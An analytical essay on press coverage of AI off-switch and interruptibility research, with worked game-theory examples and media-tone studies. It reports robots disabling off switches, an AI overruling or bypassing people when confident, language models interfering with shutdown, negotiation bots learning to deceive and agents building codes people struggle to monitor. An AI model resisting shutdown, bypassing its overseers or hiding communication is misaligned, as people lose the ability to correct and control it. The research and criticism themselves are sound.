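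The Tetris program comes from a 2013 paper by Tom Murphy in the proceedings of a tongue-in-cheek conference run by the Association for Computational Heresy. Motherboard and Popular Science both dated it correctly and described it well. KitGuru's reporter wrongly called it "Google's plan to teach an AI how to not lose at Tetris".

Other reporters misunderstood the remedy. The TrustedReviews writer, whose article TIME republished, wrote that the researchers would "tweak the AI's reward function", and ITPro's reporter wrote that they would fool the agent into expecting "an award" for shutting down. The paper's method leaves the rewards unchanged. Both descriptions are closer to Armstrong's earlier idea of "compensatory rewards", which the paper mentions as "a first stab" at the problem, so the reporters may have read that passage and missed the change of method. The TrustedReviews writer did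 understand the purpose, explaining that when somebody presses a safety button in a factory, the AI should not learn that this is bad for productivity and "plough on regardless".

Popular Science's reporter wrote that the machine would be "tricked", and compared the signal to the code words that control a brainwashed assassin in the Captain America films. This description is closer to the mathematics than it sounds, because the agent acts on the false assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that it looks as if the agent "decides" for itself to follow the interruption policy. The reporter also warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could probably read the study and remove the interruption policy from its own program, a weakness that Yudkowsky raised the following year.

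### Who introduced what

Orseau and Armstrong are responsible for the image of a person lunging for a button. In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), the Tufts University roboticists Arnold and Scheutz fairly observed that people had hailed the paper as a way to "save the world", which it never claimed to be, but that its own choice of image had encouraged readers to think of a last-ditch defence against catastrophe. They also complained that such proposals leave "largely to the imagination" what the machine is doing wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's paper does give examples of when someone might interrupt a machine, involving rain and the edge of a cliff, but they aren't in the abstract, and reporters used scenarios from films instead.

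The authors also oversold their result in a sentence about a misbehaving robot and irreversible consequences, since the theorems on Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover irreversible mistakes. At least seven reporters quoted some or all of that sentence. The Future of Humanity Institute's press release and Pickles's short notice on Oxford University's website, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, both quote it without the irreversible consequences. The reporters at Gizmodo and Futurism quoted only the part about irreversible consequences.

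The institutions did little harm, but they gave reporters little help while the first stories were being written. MIRI's announcement, the only institutional text that certainly came before the news reports, reprints the abstract and explains that corrigibility is "aimed at averting unsafe convergent instrumental policies". The button was the only vivid image on that page for a reporter on a deadline. Business Insider could not reach the researchers straight away. The Future of Humanity Institute's release had a much better image, the Mars rover, but none of the reporters in the table used it. The Oxford Martin School published its version on 8 June, after the kill switch had been in the headlines for several days.

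The outlets introduced most of the outright errors. No author or institution had written that DeepMind was building a device, that machines would make up their own rewards, or that an agent would expect a prize for switching itself off. The mathematics was hard, and Gizmodo's reporter guessed that 99 per cent of people would never understand it, but even a rushed reader could get much of the paper right. Within days, reporters at Business Insider, Engadget and Motherboard had found the results on Q-learning, the warehouse example and the open question about policy search in the same ten pages.

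It is less clear how to divide the outlets' share of the blame between reporters and headline writers, because on a small site they are often the same person. The headlines at Business Insider and 9to5Google are plainly worse than the stories, but at ITPro the story is worse. Its subheading is about "stopping robots from ruling humanity", and its opening sentence is about preventing any AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule, which the paper never attempts. Cuthbertson's line about saving the world is also in the body of the article, so it can't be blamed on a headline writer.

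Lack of space was not much of an excuse for missing the paper's central point. Despite joking about Google's plans for world domination, the entertainment site The Mary Sue fit that point into its headline, "Google and Oxford Are Working on an A.I. Kill Switch That A ...".

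## The off-switch game and the reports of self-doubting robots

In June 2017, a year after the "kill switch" headlines, the press covered a second paper about off switches. New Scientist interviewed its first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, and Inverse, BGR, Gizmodo, TechRadar and the Daily Mail also ran stories. Most said that robots would be safer with some self-doubt. According to BGR's *Messing with robots’ self-confidence could prevent the AI apocalypse* (2017), a supremely confident AI "immediately turned itself back on" after a person shut it off.

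The self-doubting robots in the reports did not exist. "The Off-Switch Game" is a work of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used no robot and trained no program. They listed what a robot and a person could each do, gave every outcome a value, and proved which choice would be best for the robot. The paper had already been online since November 2016 when the reports appeared, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had contributed it to a workshop in San Francisco on 4 February 2017.

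### Three choices for the robot

The game has one robot, one person, and one action that may be good or bad for the person. The robot moves first. It can:

1. act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch;
2. tell the person what it proposes to do and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off;
3. switch itself off.

The action has a value $U$ for the person, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot's score is the same as hers, so it has no goal that conflicts with what she wants. But it isn't sure what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people can't write down everything they care about, so the robot starts out uncertain about $U$ and treats her decision as evidence. They measured the robot's incentive to wait as

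$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $E$ is the expected value given the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two choices. If $\Delta$ is above 0, waiting is the robot's best choice.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A person who always judges correctly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for her is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. $\Delta$ is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, and the robot should leave its off switch enabled.

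Theorem 1 generalizes this result. If the person is perfectly rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The proof is short. Compared with acting immediately, waiting changes the result only if the person presses the switch. A rational person does that only when the action would hurt her, so waiting avoids a loss. Compared with switching off, waiting changes the result only if she lets the robot go ahead, which she does only when the action would help her. In the example those two gains are 6 and 7, and $\Delta$ is the smaller one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never leaves a rational decision maker worse off on average.

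The robot vacuum cleaner that hides under the bed, by contrast, treats the owner pressing the switch as a random event with a 50% chance, unrelated to whether vacuuming is a good idea. If the person pressed the switch at random in the new example too, waiting would be worth only half of 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that "Corrigibility" had in effect modelled the person as a random event, and that this is why its agents could at best become indifferent to the switch.

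### How much human error a robot should tolerate

If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. This is less than 1, the value of acting at once, only when *e* exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46. So this robot would wait even for someone who is wrong nearly half the time.

A more confident robot tolerates less human error. The table keeps the values at +10 and −20 and changes only the probability the robot assigns to the good outcome.

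| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In every row, waiting for a perfect judge is at least as good as acting at once. The robot has a reason to bypass the person only if it is confident and the person makes mistakes. At 99% confidence, it will wait for someone who is wrong one time in a hundred, but not for someone who is wrong three times in a hundred. A completely certain robot gains nothing by asking and loses something if the person might be wrong, so waiting is tied for the best choice only if the person never makes mistakes. In the top row, the robot expects the action to do harm, so if the person is too unreliable, it switches itself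 off instead of acting.

In the paper, people err less when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

In this formula $e$ is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person is. If $\beta$ is 10, she wrongly stops the good action in the first example 27% of the time, but wrongly allows the much worse one only 12% of the time. Waiting is worth about 4.4, so the robot still waits.

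Theorem 2 covers a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The first term is the benefit of asking the person. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, and with $\pi'$, which measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises. If she decides at random, $\pi'$ is 0 and asking has no benefit. The second term is what the robot would lose if its best guess were overruled for reasons unrelated to the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules that guess.

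Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty because its task is clear, and a toddler can't tell whether it is driving badly. The researchers thought it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". The example is about the passenger's judgement, and they added that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The paper is about machines that accept shutdown, but it also gives conditions under which a well-designed machine should refuse.

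### Too much doubt

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a cautious designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible, but that would also make it worse at choosing what to propose. Suppose a robot offers its owner either tea or coffee each morning, and its records show that she wants coffee nine days in ten. If it trusts the records, it offers coffee every day and is right on nine days in ten, but if its designer has programmed it to ignore them, it guesses and is right on only five. The owner can refuse the wrong drink, but she then gets no drink on half her mornings. With ten drinks on the menu, the guessing robot would be right only one day in ten.

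Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how much the robot is worth to a customer. Its value is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. They took this as a sign that oversight will get harder to arrange as machines make more complicated decisions.

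*The Off-Switch Game* compares its model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a toy problem meant to stand in for many messier ones. The robot makes a single decision, disabling the switch carries no penalty, and the person knows what the robot plans to do. The researchers left for later work the question of whether a robot would have reason to manipulate the person it learns from. In a passage that Geere quoted in TechRadar's *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society*, they also planned to study series of decisions and "the impacts of model misspecification", meaning what happens when the robot's picture of the person is wrong.

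### Objections and extensions

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the original relied on an unrealistic bell curve and an equally unrealistic formula for human error. They worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that its choice depends on just five statistics. This makes the theory more general but does not change its main idea.

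Wrong beliefs are a more serious problem. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises Carey's 2018 work, a robot with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even though it is trying to serve her. In the first example, a robot that believes its owner is wrong half the time will bypass her even if she is never wrong. The designer therefore has to give the robot a good model of the person as well as the right amount of doubt.

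Nothing in the game keeps a robot uncertain, either. One that has watched its owner for years might move from the 70% row of the table to the 99% row, and would then overrule a person who is wrong one time in thirty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates the danger that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. If the 99% is accurate, overruling the owner could be the right decision. According to *The Veto Variable*, Smitha Milli and three of the four original authors found that a robot which acts on what it has inferred about a person's preferences can serve an imperfect person better than one that follows her literal orders. But a robot that is 99% sure and mistaken would also overrule its owner, and the off switch is mainly meant for that case.

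In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questioned the comparison with free information. He argued that an AI agent might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain of learning what people really prefer. Theorem 1 assumes that neither problem arises, because its robot calculates expected values and its perfectly rational person reveals, by allowing or stopping the action, whether it would help her.

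In the original game the person also knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, dropped this assumption. Russell was one of the six authors. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows only whether the code it has for the job is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

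| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 she refuses, because the code would be worth −1 on average, and on version 2.0 she agrees, because it would be worth 2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Both are rational and have the same goal, yet under the best plan the assistant acts without asking half the time. Garber and colleagues also proved that two obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

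The robot must also be able to ask without penalty. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the original game depend on this. In the 99% row, waiting for a perfect judge gains the robot only 0.2, so it would not wake its owner to ask if the penalty for waking her were larger than that. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for asking and overseeing, in a game where the person and the AI each know something the other doesn't. If the AI in this game asks only when it has seen signs of trouble, the person learns about the trouble from being asked, which she couldn't do if it always asked.

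Two other extensions change why the robot defers or what it can do. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and the original game is a special case with a single decision. The AI defers because of the rewards it has learned to expect, not because it started out uncertain about what the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command, and the robot can block the command or cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues had wanted an agent with no reason to do either.

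### A calculation reported as an experiment

Reporters in June 2017 had only the original paper and Hadfield-Menell's interview to work from. Templeton's Inverse article, *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control*, described "experimenters" whose confident robots stopped listening to them. The popular science site ZME Science wrote that the team had "set up an experiment". Gizmodo opened by asking whether AI could become "a spineless weenie that longs for our approval", but was otherwise more careful than the others.

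| Report | What the researchers did | What a confident robot does | Whether the person's judgement matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton, for Inverse | Tested robots | "Learned to deactivate the switch" | Yes, with a child in a car |
| BGR | Ran a simulation from a mathematical model | "Immediately turned itself back on" | No |
| Geere, for TechRadar | Ran simulations | "Turned themselves right back on" | No |
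| ZME Science | Set up an experiment with a mathematical model | Never lets anyone switch it off | Yes, with children in a car |
| Gizmodo | Created a mathematical model | Overrides the person if "it believes it should" | Yes, stated directly |

In the model, a robot cannot turn itself back on. The robot moves first, and the game ends once the person switches it off. To keep running, it has to disable the switch beforehand. Geere's next sentence, about a less confident robot that "stayed off" even when it judged that it was doing a good job, appears almost word for word in eeDesignIt's *Self-doubting robots override humans’ wishes*, so the two probably had a common source. eeDesignIt's headline has the result backwards, since the article describes the less confident robots as the obedient ones.

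The paper's vocabulary made the mistake easier. It describes players who take turns and includes graphs of how the robot's incentive changes as its uncertainty grows. "Simulation" isn't an absurd word for that, though the graphs come from the model's equations and nobody observed a program making decisions. "Learned" is harder to excuse, because the robot in the game never gets a second turn to use what it has learned.

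"The Off-Switch Game" proves results about a robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined as a maximiser of expected value. The robot disables its switch whenever that has the higher expected value because this follows from the definition, whereas an experiment could have turned out differently from what they expected. A reader of Inverse would instead have concluded that researchers at Berkeley had seen machines resist them, which would be much stronger evidence that real machines are dangerous. Templeton misreported the interruptibility paper in the same way, writing that "Google found" that robots may try to avoid the researchers who always deactivate them. Orseau and Armstrong had not found this, because they ran no experiments either.

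Similar mistakes continued after 2017. Willison (2023) quoted highlights from an aerospace conference that described a "simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its operator because the operator kept vetoing its strikes. An update later explained that the test was a "thought experiment", so the error was already in the conference's own highlights. By 2026 there were real tests of language models to report. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes one in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

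### Confident about what?

The reports called a proof an experiment, and they also made a subtler mistake by treating the robot's confidence as the thing that decides whether it obeys. ZME Science put this most strongly, writing that a very confident machine "would never" let a person switch it off and that one with low confidence "would always" allow it.

Neither half of the claim is true of the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the robot's reasoning for leaving the switch alone "goes through even if **R** [the robot] is highly confident" that its action is good, provided the person is rational. In the 99% row of the table, the robot is nearly sure of itself and still waits for a reliable person. In the 50% row, a robot with much more doubt stops waiting if the person is wrong more than a third of the time.

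BGR also wrongly described the robot's confidence as being about its "own actions and abilities". In the model, the robot succeeds at whatever it tries to do, and its only doubt is whether the person will be glad. That doubt doesn't depend on how skilful the robot is. "Self-doubt" and BGR's "anxiety" make uncertainty about the person sound like a trait of the robot's character. FinTech Futures' *How do you stop AI from taking over the world?* extended the joke with a list of neurotic programs, including Conceited Carl, who is too busy with his hair to dominate the world.

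The reporters could fairly answer that nobody is a perfect judge, so a sufficiently confident robot will have a reason to bypass any real person. In the abstract, the perfectly rational person is a "special case". That is a good defence of the headline, but the simplified version leaves out half of the remedy. It implies that engineers can only make the robot less confident, when they can also help the person judge better, for example by having the robot describe its plan in terms she can follow. In the 99% row, the robot again has a reason to wait if the person's mistakes fall from three in a hundred to one, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

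Of the five reports in the table, only Gizmodo's named both parts. It explained that the robot's confidence depends on how useful it thinks it is and on "its lack of confidence in human decision making". It also said that the study reaches no conclusion about how much confidence is too much.

### What came from the interview

Some of the simplification came from Hadfield-Menell. His main example, which Gizmodo credited to New Scientist's interview, was Facebook's newsfeed, which predicted well what people would click on without checking whether it should show it to them. ZME Science quoted him as saying that with some self-doubt built into Facebook's software, "we might not have had such a problem with fake news". Templeton added the example of Microsoft's racist chatbot and wrote that the researchers thought their insight could prevent more such debacles.

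The newsfeed, which the paper doesn't discuss, is a good example of a system that takes its objective for granted, but it wasn't disabling anyone's off switch. The remedy in the reports was to refer suspicious links to a human referee, who would have to be paid and might be biased, whereas in the game the robot loses nothing by asking and the person knows what she wants. A busy reader could easily have thought that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had designed a cure for fake news.

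The interview's other examples were fairer. Hadfield-Menell returned to the toddler in the car, and most of the reports repeated some version of it. In ZME Science's version, the car should refuse to hand control to a child but should stop when an adult tells it to. This shows that the robot's choice depends on who is pressing the switch, a condition ZME Science left out of its summary. But the report presented it as an exception to a rule about confidence, when it is part of the rule. Hadfield-Menell also described a coffee robot that might behave differently in the morning if it knew that people needed it most then. The example is homely, but it accurately illustrates uncertainty that matches the evidence.

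Templeton extended the car example to a Facebook news program whose human overseer tells it never to publish articles with a certain political slant. He suggested that the program might notice that this conflicts with what people like to read, and ignore the "unhelpful human meddling". But this example involves both an overseer and readers, while the off-switch game has only one person.

"The Off-Switch Game" also uses the word "confidence", and warns designers about agents that are "overconfident" or "under-confident". Reporters added the details about anxiety, experimenters and a robot that came back on.

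Even a short account could avoid these mistakes. Intelligent Automation Network's *Programming fatalistic, uncertain or suicidal AI*, a trade article, called the scenario "hypothetical" and wrote that systems uncertain about their purpose are "less likely" to block access to an off switch. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a later profile of Hadfield-Menell, covers the danger of human error as well in a single sentence: an AI told to maximise its chance of completing a task would tend to disable its off switch, because somebody might flip it by accident.

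## Whether these reports were typical of AI coverage

People remember the reports on kill switches and self-doubting robots for their headlines, so these reports are a poor guide to how the press usually covered AI. They may have been typical, or a few lurid stories among thousands of dull ones. Other papers from the same two years offer some evidence, and several researchers have since analysed thousands of AI articles.

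### Three more papers about control

In June 2016, about three weeks after the first reports on interruptible agents, Dario Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They argued that researchers could already study accidents, meaning unintended harm, in ordinary machine learning systems. The paper reports no experiments and mainly describes five problems: side effects, cheating on the reward, tasks that are impractical to check often, dangerous experiments during learning, and unfamiliar surroundings. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it isn't penalized for doing so, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess.

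The Verge's headline about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" simply referred to five key problems for robot safety. Google researchers had worked on both this paper and "Safely Interruptible Agents", and both are about machines that go wrong without malice. One obvious difference is that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the example of a broken vase, while "Safely Interruptible Agents" referred to a big red button. A single headline can't prove that the image affected the coverage, but it does show that the press could report on a Google AI safety paper without writing about an uprising.

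A year later, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, received worse coverage. The paper describes a way to teach agents goals that nobody knows how to write down as a reward function. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward. With about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Wired's headline was "Two Giants of AI Team Up to Head Off the Robot Apocalypse". Companies later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions, a use the headline did little to suggest.

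In November 2017 Leike and colleagues published a set of small grid games that test agents for eight safety problems, including safe interruptibility. Each game gives the agent a reward and also has a performance score hidden from the agent, so an agent can earn a high reward and still fail. In the interruptibility game, one square on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time. A button off the direct route disables that square, and the agent is supposed to leave the button alone. Leike and colleagues tested two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the games satisfactorily. This was a real experiment in which a program could disable its own off switch, unlike the off-switch game, which reporters had wrongly described that June as an experiment.

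Fortune covered DeepMind's work with games in Meyer's *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games* (2017), whose headline goes on to ask whether AI can "Break Free and Kill Us All". The article is much calmer. Meyer wrote that DeepMind wanted to find out whether AIs can learn to cheat, and added that many people think Musk's and Hawking's fears are overblown. Meyer also described the work on human preferences correctly in one sentence. But no result from these games could have answered the headline's question, because the agents can only move around a small board.

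### Facebook's bargaining bots

Some of the most alarming headlines of 2017 were about a paper that had nothing to do with controlling AI. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of what the items are worth, 10 points in total. They have to agree by typed message on who gets what, and if they don't, both score nothing.

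The researchers, most of them at Facebook, collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a program to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, scoring it by the value of what it won, and had it simulate the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. With both changes, it beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2 on average. It beat people by only 4.6 to 4.2. Because it bargained harder, more people walked away, and it reached a deal in 57% of negotiations, compared with about 76% for the imitator.

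The famous "secret language" appeared when two programs learned from each other. Their score depended only on the items they won, so they had no reason to stick to English. According to Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026), "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. That is efficient between two bots but useless with a person, and Facebook wanted bots that could bargain with people. Lewis and colleagues made two changes to their training:

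- Only one of the two programs kept learning. Its partner stayed fixed, as the version that imitated people.
- After every four updates from reinforcement learning, they gave the program one update on the human conversations.

They described both changes in the June paper, about six weeks before newspapers reported a shutdown.

The story grew in stages. On 14 June, Facebook wrote on its engineering blog that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Phys.org reported the research that day under the mild headline *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017). A month later, Fast Company's design site wrote that researchers had noticed the bots chattering in a new language, and added, "Then they stopped it." Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* carried the same line. The day after Fast Company's article, Musk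 told a meeting of American governors that AI was an existential threat. By 1 August, BGR had described engineers who "panic, pull plug", as Quartz noted, and an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

The word "language" came from Facebook and "stopped" came from a fairly sober magazine article, while later reporters added the fear. "Stopped" was partly true. Lewis told Snopes that his team had ended the experiments in which the bots drifted away from English, but that "there was no panic" and the project continued. He said that if changing an experiment's settings counts as shutting down AI, then every AI researcher does it whenever they stop a job on a machine. Reporters described this ordinary change to an experiment as the use of a kill switch, much as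 they had described a theorem as a kill switch in 2016.

Corrections came almost at once. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) recounts that the BBC sent a technology reporter to look into stories in the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph, all of which came from the same Facebook blog post. The Register's correction wrongly attributed the gibberish to "a software bug", although the program had done exactly what its score rewarded. It also quoted Lipton, who said that the bots were no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles" but blamed journalists and also corporate laboratories, which he said promoted their breakthroughs too aggressively. Not every expert was reassuring. Gizmodo found a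 British tabloid quoting a robotics professor who warned that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their programs had "learnt to deceive" although nobody had designed them to. A program would pretend to want an item that was worthless to it, then give the item up as a concession. Anyone worried about controlling AI could have found this more interesting than the programs' language, which is what the headlines that Quartz and Gizmodo collected are about.

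The press ran a similar story in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to be asking for private channels that people couldn't read. One science website reported that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity. Batra told Kahn that it was like watching the same film over and over. Kahn pointed out that Facebook's bots had drifted into shorthand because it worked, whereas the Moltbook agents were language models, probably imitating science fiction and human chat. Their training text no doubt included press coverage of Batra's own experiment. Of the three most viral screenshots, two led back to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

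Kahn did not dismiss the underlying worry that agents that learn mainly by reinforcement and have to cooperate might well develop codes that people struggle to monitor. Facebook's researchers had run into a small, harmless case of this and dealt with it, which would have made a reasonable news story.

### The balance before ChatGPT

Three of these four papers got at least one lurid headline, but people still talk about these papers, and dull reports are harder to find later. Counting articles avoids this selection problem. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, started with more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point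 scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked particular hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or people losing control of AI.

Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control, although this fear had more than tripled as a share of AI articles since the 1980s. Even 231 may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked the paragraphs marked this way for military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express the concern. Their data end in May 2016, days before the first reports on the big red button, so they show what readers were used to but do not cover the kill switch stories.

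British coverage two years later was friendly largely because it focused on company news. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of AI news in six mainstream outlets for the Reuters Institute at Oxford and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A reporter covering a product launch starts from a press release that promotes the product. Such coverage can be too kind to the industry without mentioning robot uprisings, which were the other half of Lipton's complaint.

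Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the claim that the press is biased against AI by running news coverage through software that scores the emotional tone of text. They concluded, in the words of the paper's title, that the analysis "Does Not Support Claims of Negative Bias". This is evidence that AI news was not mostly hostile. It is weaker evidence about particular stories, partly because it is often hard to tell why such software gave an article its score, as Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) objected in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. Still, their review of earlier research found that most studies had reached the same broad conclusion, with a slight drift towards the negative over time.

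### More warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues then compared the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Sun, the Daily Mail and Fox News. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842.

Software sorted the sentences mentioning AI into "semantic frames". A semantic frame is a typical situation with roles to fill, a narrower idea than the framing of a whole report. The verb "warn", for instance, implies a situation in which someone warns about something. The share of warning frames tripled after ChatGPT's release, and the share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

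A sentence about danger can present AI as a protection, for example when it catches fraudsters, so Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 of these sentences. AI was the source of danger in about a third of those from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unexplained threats from AI also rose, from about 15% of the sentences to about 29%. The vague alarm that critics had complained about in 2015 was therefore more common on popular sites by 2023.

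*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which dangers the press reports, using 42,853 AI articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model listed the negative effects mentioned in each article and found at least one in 16,312 of them, or 38%. Of those 16,312 articles, half mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and a third mentioned legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7% mentioned existential risks, which included extinction and losing control of AI. The share was somewhat higher in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%).

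The share of coverage about control depends heavily on how researchers define the topic. The same three researchers used a different list of risks in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from six countries that reported negative effects of AI. The category for AI safety, failures and limitations accounted for 20% of the American articles, but it included both extinction and complaints that ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. Right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction, and left-wing outlets on the weak safeguards.

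| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Mentions of losing control, compared with all paragraphs containing "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "robot" | About 3% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles mentioning existential risks, out of all AI articles | About 3% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | The same articles, out of those that report any harm | 7% |
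| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | American articles on AI safety, failures and limitations, out of those that report any harm | 20% |

The second row is a calculation from the published figures. The 27-country results are also rough, because the language model put about 15% of the effects that people checked into a plainly wrong category. Even allowing for large errors, losing control of AI was a minority subject, well behind jobs, deception and discrimination.

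*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) sorted 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers by whether they argued about concrete risks in the near future, hypothetical or existential risks, or no risk. From 2022 onwards the emphasis moved towards the near future, even while Tegmark, who is Swedish, and the Future of Life Institute were calling for a pause in AI development.

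Negative coverage of AI may also have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models to state the moral of each story and judge its tone. North American stories were much more likely than those from other regions to carry a moral about caution. But North American articles about AI were less likely to be negative than those on other subjects, at an estimated 33% against 41%. In the other regions, the figure for AI was 13 to 15%. When Piper and Pearman allowed for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and everywhere else shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. A critic who reads mainly American newspapers could easily mistake their generally negative tone for a prejudice against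 AI.

### How friendly coverage can contain lurid reports

Coverage of a small subject can be badly wrong without much changing the overall tone of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, and 30 of them are about losing control of it. Of the other 970, 600 are optimistic, 200 are pessimistic and the rest are neutral. Optimistic articles outnumber pessimistic ones by 3.2 to 1 if all 30 articles on control are optimistic, and still by 2.6 to 1 if all 30 are pessimistic. Sofge could therefore be right about the stories he attacked while Fast and Horvitz are right about the New York Times.

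The two sides were also often reading different publications. Ryazanov and colleagues noted that the New York Times was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive studies. The kill switch story spread through Engadget, HotHardware, TechRadar and similar sites, which researchers sampling serious newspapers would miss. These counts also give every article the same weight, regardless of how many people read it.

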